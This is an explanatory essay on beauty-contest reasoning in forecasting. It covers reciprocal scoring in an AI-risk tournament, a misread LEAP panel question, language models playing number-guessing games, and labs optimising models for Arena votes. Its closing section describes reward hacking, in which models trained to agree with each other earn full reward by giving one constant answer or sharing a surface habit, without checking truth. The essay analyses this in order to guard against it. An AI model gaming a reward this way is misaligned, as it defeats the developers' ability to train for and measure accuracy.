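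This design asked for a forecast and a prediction of others' forecasts separately, whereas the original method uses one number for both. A participant with an unusual view could state it and still score well by predicting that others would disagree. However, the score did not directly reward participants for getting their own forecasts right.

The participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of the risk from AI. The table shows median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe means AI kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

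| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (30; 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The large drop among experts, from 3% to 0.24%, depends on a top group of only five people. The median of five forecasts is one person's forecast, so a different expert in the middle could have changed the result a great deal.

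If people who predict others well are also better at predicting the world, their low estimates deserve extra weight. Hadshar reports some evidence that reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. In her results, superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's opinions.

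Something similar could have happened among the experts. People often assume that others think as they do, so an expert who was already sceptical about AI risk would have found it easier to predict the superforecasters, without being any better informed about AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had called scores of this kind a "silver standard", below the gold standard of checking forecasts against outcomes. They wanted researchers to trust the scores only where they proved their value, for example by predicting results that can be checked. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published a first check in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

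Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The check covered scores on three language-model benchmarks and the date when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to what happened, and experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. A participant who perfectly predicted the superforecasters' answers to these questions would therefore have predicted underestimates.

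These four results don't show that the experts are right about extinction. All four reflect the same surprise, that AI improved faster than people expected, and two of them concern mathematics. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were more overoptimistic than the other group about some climate technologies. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change.

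The check also found almost no relationship between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. This weakens the case for trusting the high scorers' low estimates. If they gave low estimates because they were better forecasters, the most accurate participants should have given low estimates too, and they didn't. The institute's summary of the check doesn't report the most direct test, which would compare participants' reciprocal scores with their accuracy on the resolved questions.

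### When a share of votes becomes a probability

The institute later set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Most of its questions concern measurable outcomes, such as how much electricity AI will use. But one asked panellists to predict how the panel would vote. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened.

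*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported the experts' average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. A critic's response, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), quotes the question, which asks for a share of votes. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

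Take a panellist who really does think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

The institute scores this question by squared error, so her best answer is 36%, although she doesn't expect that share in either case. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case.

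The same calculation can recover a panellist's probability from her answer. If she expects the same voting pattern and answers 23%, she gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Her answer would equal her probability if she expected the panel to be unanimous and correct, or if the mistaken votes cancelled out.

Critics also doubted that panellists had answered the question as written. Its scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster said he had misread it. Some people may have given their own probability of rapid progress, others the probability that most of the panel would choose it, and others the share of the panel's votes it would get. If so, readers cannot work out from the average answer how likely the panel thought rapid progress was.

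Murphy and colleagues corrected the wording to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. They defended the question, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the votes and score everyone's prediction. They also trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. A stubborn panellist might call any outcome "rapid" and still predict how everyone else will vote. The question was one of 18, so the report's main findings did not depend on it.

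Those are good reasons to ask the question, but the answer still isn't a probability. The critics suggested also asking panellists for their own probability of each scenario, and for the share of votes they would expect if that scenario came true. Panellists' own probabilities can't be scored if people disagree about what happened, but readers would learn what the experts believe. The 2022 tournament had already collected participants' own forecasts separately from their predictions of everyone else's.

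## What happens when AI systems forecast, compete and judge by anticipating others?

Language models can take part in a beauty contest by playing against people, forecasting alongside them, competing for their votes, or supplying the answers that decide another model's score. Only some of these arrangements reward anyone for matching others.

### Language models in the number game

In the p-beauty contest, language models usually choose lower numbers than people do. Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025), in *Strategizing with AI*, gave five models the rules of 16 contests that earlier researchers had run with people. Each prompt described the opponents, and each model answered it 50 times. The models did not play against anyone, so their choices can only be compared with those people had made. The table shows average choices in four contests with p = 2/3. The middle two describe opponents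 with high or low scores on the cognitive reflection test, which measures how carefully people think. A dash marks an average that the paper does not report.

| Player | 17 students | 23 high scorers | 23 low scorers | One student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 36.7 | – | – | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 8.6 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 21.7 |
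| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 0.4 | 24.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 0.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |

The first column shows the results of repeating Nagel's experiment, where the winning number was about 25. The two GPT models would have come close to winning, and Llama would usually have lost.

All five models chose lower numbers against the high scorers than against the low scorers. However, the prompts told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. The lower numbers could therefore come from reasoning about clever opponents or from playing the part of a clever person.

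The two-player game is more revealing because 0 is always a safe choice. Alekseenko and colleagues concluded that none of the models recognised this. Llama's guesses averaged 18.7 against a student but only 0.9 against someone from a conference on decision-making, whereas a player who understood why 0 is safe would have chosen it against both.

### Reasoning or recall?

The number game is famous, so it may appear many times in a model's training data. A low guess could come from reasoning about what others will choose, or from recalling that the textbook answer is 0.

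In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) reworded the two-player game to make it harder to recognise. Four models averaged between 11.2 and 29.7, still below the students' 35.6. None ever chose 0, although about a tenth of students and more than a third of professionals had done so. The models seemed to be playing the many-player version, which the researchers suspect dominates the training data.

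In a second paper, *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) moved the permitted range from 0–100 to 100–200. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the larger of two models, gave fewer valid guesses than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers took this as a sign that the larger model was overfitted to the familiar game. But careless reasoning could produce the same mistake. Two-thirds of 150, the midpoint of the new range, is 100, and two-thirds of that is 66.7, which is below the permitted minimum.

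Small changes to the prompt also had a large effect. In the ordinary two-player game, Sonnet chose 0 in 2 of 100 attempts with a plain prompt. When Trencsenyi and colleagues told it to answer three questions first (what kind of situation this is, what kind of person it is, and what such a person should do), it chose 0 in 52 of 100. The questions don't mention the safe choice, 0, but they give the model more room to work through the problem. With other prompts the figure ranged from 0 to 11, so a test with a single prompt is weak evidence of how far a model can reason.

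*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) argues that language models recall their answers. Teo tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model and found that each concentrated on one or two numbers, whereas people's answers were more spread out. The largest model almost always answered 44.44, even when Teo raised the setting that makes its output more random. This is the highest number left after twice ruling out numbers that cannot win, a way of reasoning that fitted Nagel's players poorly.

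Teo's main evidence comes from a different game, in which four players repeatedly decide how many tokens to put into a shared pot. People's contributions usually fall over the rounds, by about 0.9 tokens a round in the data Teo used, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Even when the prompt identified the last round, after which cooperation can bring no further benefit, the largest model nearly always kept contributing. Teo concludes that the models retrieve a way of playing that suits the type of game and don't revise it as the game unfolds. This may hold only for small models, since Teo mentions a benchmark in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round.

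A better test would change the right answer from one opponent to the next, so that remembering a famous solution wouldn't help. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does this by pitting four models against opponents who reason to a set depth, from level 0 to level 9, in games other than the beauty contest. The prompt either describes the opponent's depth or leaves the model to infer it from past choices.

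### Playing against people, and people playing against models

Newer models do not clearly play better. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in the two-thirds game against recorded choices from MobLab, a platform for economics games. Each model saw the averages of earlier rounds and tried to win the next one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did best, winning 17% of the time. GPT 5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT 5.4 won 8%, slightly less than the far smaller Qwen3-4B. Whether 17% is a good result depends on group size, since equally skilled players would each win 10% of the time in a group of ten and 25% in a group of four.

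Skill at economics problems did not explain the difference. GPT 5.4 correctly answered 95.6% of the questions from an international economics contest, compared with 78.4% for GPT-4.1. GPT 5.4 seems to have gone wrong by expecting too much of people. When Huang and colleagues asked for a first-round number without providing any history, its choices differed from people's by 35.5 points on average. The gap would be the same if people averaged 35.5 and the model always answered 0.

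The models could describe human behaviour better than they could use it. When Huang and colleagues asked them to state how a whole population would choose in each of nine game roles, including the number game, GPT 5.4's average error fell from 31.4 points to 9.4. A model can therefore predict other players fairly well and still pick its own number without using that prediction. When a model has to predict other forecasters, it may matter a lot whether it is asked for its own answer or for a description of everyone else's.

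People also choose different numbers when they think they are playing against models. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a three-player game for £3, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The average choice fell from 29 to 23, and the share of students choosing 0 rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the chatbots, six expected the chatbots to reason their way to 0, and four expected them to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize, although the three players could have shared it by all choosing any other number.

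Some of the change may have come from practice, because every student played against people first. In one session, the three-player game against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros remains but is also less certain (p = 0.066).

Both chatbots, early versions by today's standards, had chosen 50. The students who expected brilliant opponents were wrong, but their mistake did not reduce their payoffs, because if two players choose 50, the third wins with any lower number, including 0. The students therefore could not have learned from their payoffs that they had misjudged the chatbots.

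### Forecasting with the crowd's answer in view

An AI forecaster scored against the outcome is not rewarded for matching other forecasts, but it can still earn a good score by copying a market price or a crowd's forecast if it has seen one.

Suppose a prediction market gives an event a 70% chance, and that is the true probability. A model that repeats 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A model that works alone and arrives at 60% has an expected score of 0.22, which is worse, but it may have found new information, while the first model added none. A high score from a model that can see the market price shows that the model is useful to someone without access to the price, but not that it could replace the traders who set that price.

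To measure what a model adds, an organiser can score it with and without access to the crowd's forecast, then check whether combining its independent forecast with the crowd's improves on the crowd alone. A less accurate model can still help if its errors differ enough from the crowd's. For example, if its typical error is twice the crowd's, giving it some weight improves on the crowd alone as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5.

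The same arithmetic applies to a group of AI models. If their errors are independent, averaging 100 equally good forecasts removes 99% of the squared error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes only about half, so the 100 models together are about as good as two independent ones. Forecasts cluster in Morris and Shin's model because people gain from agreement, but AI models' forecasts can cluster without that incentive because the models have learned from much the same text.

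The number games give indirect evidence of this. Across nine tasks, the leading general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined varied only 53% to 70% as much as people did. In Teo's experiments, raising the randomness setting spread a model's choices around a single answer without producing the variety found among people. Mixing models with different settings worked better, raising the relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human figure of 0.200. These results don't measure how correlated forecasts of real events are, but they suggest that an organiser who wants independent opinions should use different systems instead of asking one many times.

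If a thousand traders in a market consult the same model, they may appear to have reached the same view independently. Their trades would push the price towards the model's estimate, including its mistakes. A trader who plans to sell early could also easily predict the others by asking the same model. The model's answer would then become a focal point, and even a trader who thought it was wrong might follow it until they sold.

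### Competing for votes

On the website Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking, so a laboratory gains by predicting what voters like. This is Keynes's second degree of guessing. The guessing goes no further because nobody pays the voters to agree with each other, so they can choose the answer they prefer.

Laboratories can test several variants of a model on these voters and keep the one that scores best. Part of the winner's lead is luck. If ten variants are equally good and each measured score has a random error of about 10 points, the top scorer will appear about 15 points better than it is. Scoring the winner on new votes removes this bias. But a variant that leads because voters like its tone or its longer answers will do well in the new votes too, and it is a better model only for readers who want those qualities.

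Some prediction markets let traders bet on which company has the best AI model. If a contract settles on Arena's ranking, traders who hold it to the end are forecasting what Arena's voters will like and how well the laboratories will satisfy them. A contract with the same title that settles on a mathematics benchmark could have a different winner, so anyone who reads the price as a forecast of AI progress needs to check the rules first.

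### Training models to agree

Some training methods come closer to Keynes's original game by rewarding agreement among a model's own answers. When nobody has the correct answers, a developer can ask the model the same question many times and reward every attempt that matches its most common answer.

Training a model to give its own majority answer can improve accuracy if the model is right more often than not. Suppose it answers 100 questions, each with one tempting wrong answer. It is right 60% of the time on 60 of them and 40% of the time on the other 40, for an overall accuracy of 52%. With 101 attempts at each question, the majority answer has about a 98% chance of being right on the first set and wrong on the second. If training makes the model always give the majority answer, its accuracy rises to about 60%. But it now gets nearly all of the other 40 questions wrong every time, and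 asking again no longer reveals its uncertainty because its answers don't vary.

A model can also earn the full reward with less effort by answering "1" to every question, because its answers always agree with each other. As in Keynes's game, any answer that everyone gives is an equilibrium.

Peer prediction can rule out this trick. One simple version scores two models on how often they agree, minus how often they would agree by chance. Chance agreement is measured by comparing one model's answer to one question with the other's answer to a different question. Suppose half of a set of statements are true, and each model independently judges 80% of them correctly. They agree on 68% of the statements and would agree on 50% by chance, so they score 18 points. Two models that always say "true" agree on every statement, but their chance agreement is also 100%, so they score zero.

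The correction fails if the models share a more complicated habit. If half the statements are long, both models might call every long statement true and every short one false. They would then agree on every statement, compared with 50% by chance, so they would score 50 points, far more than the honest pair, without considering whether any statement is true. Models trained on the same text are especially likely to share such habits, so a developer who rewards agreement still needs to check it against some questions with known answers.
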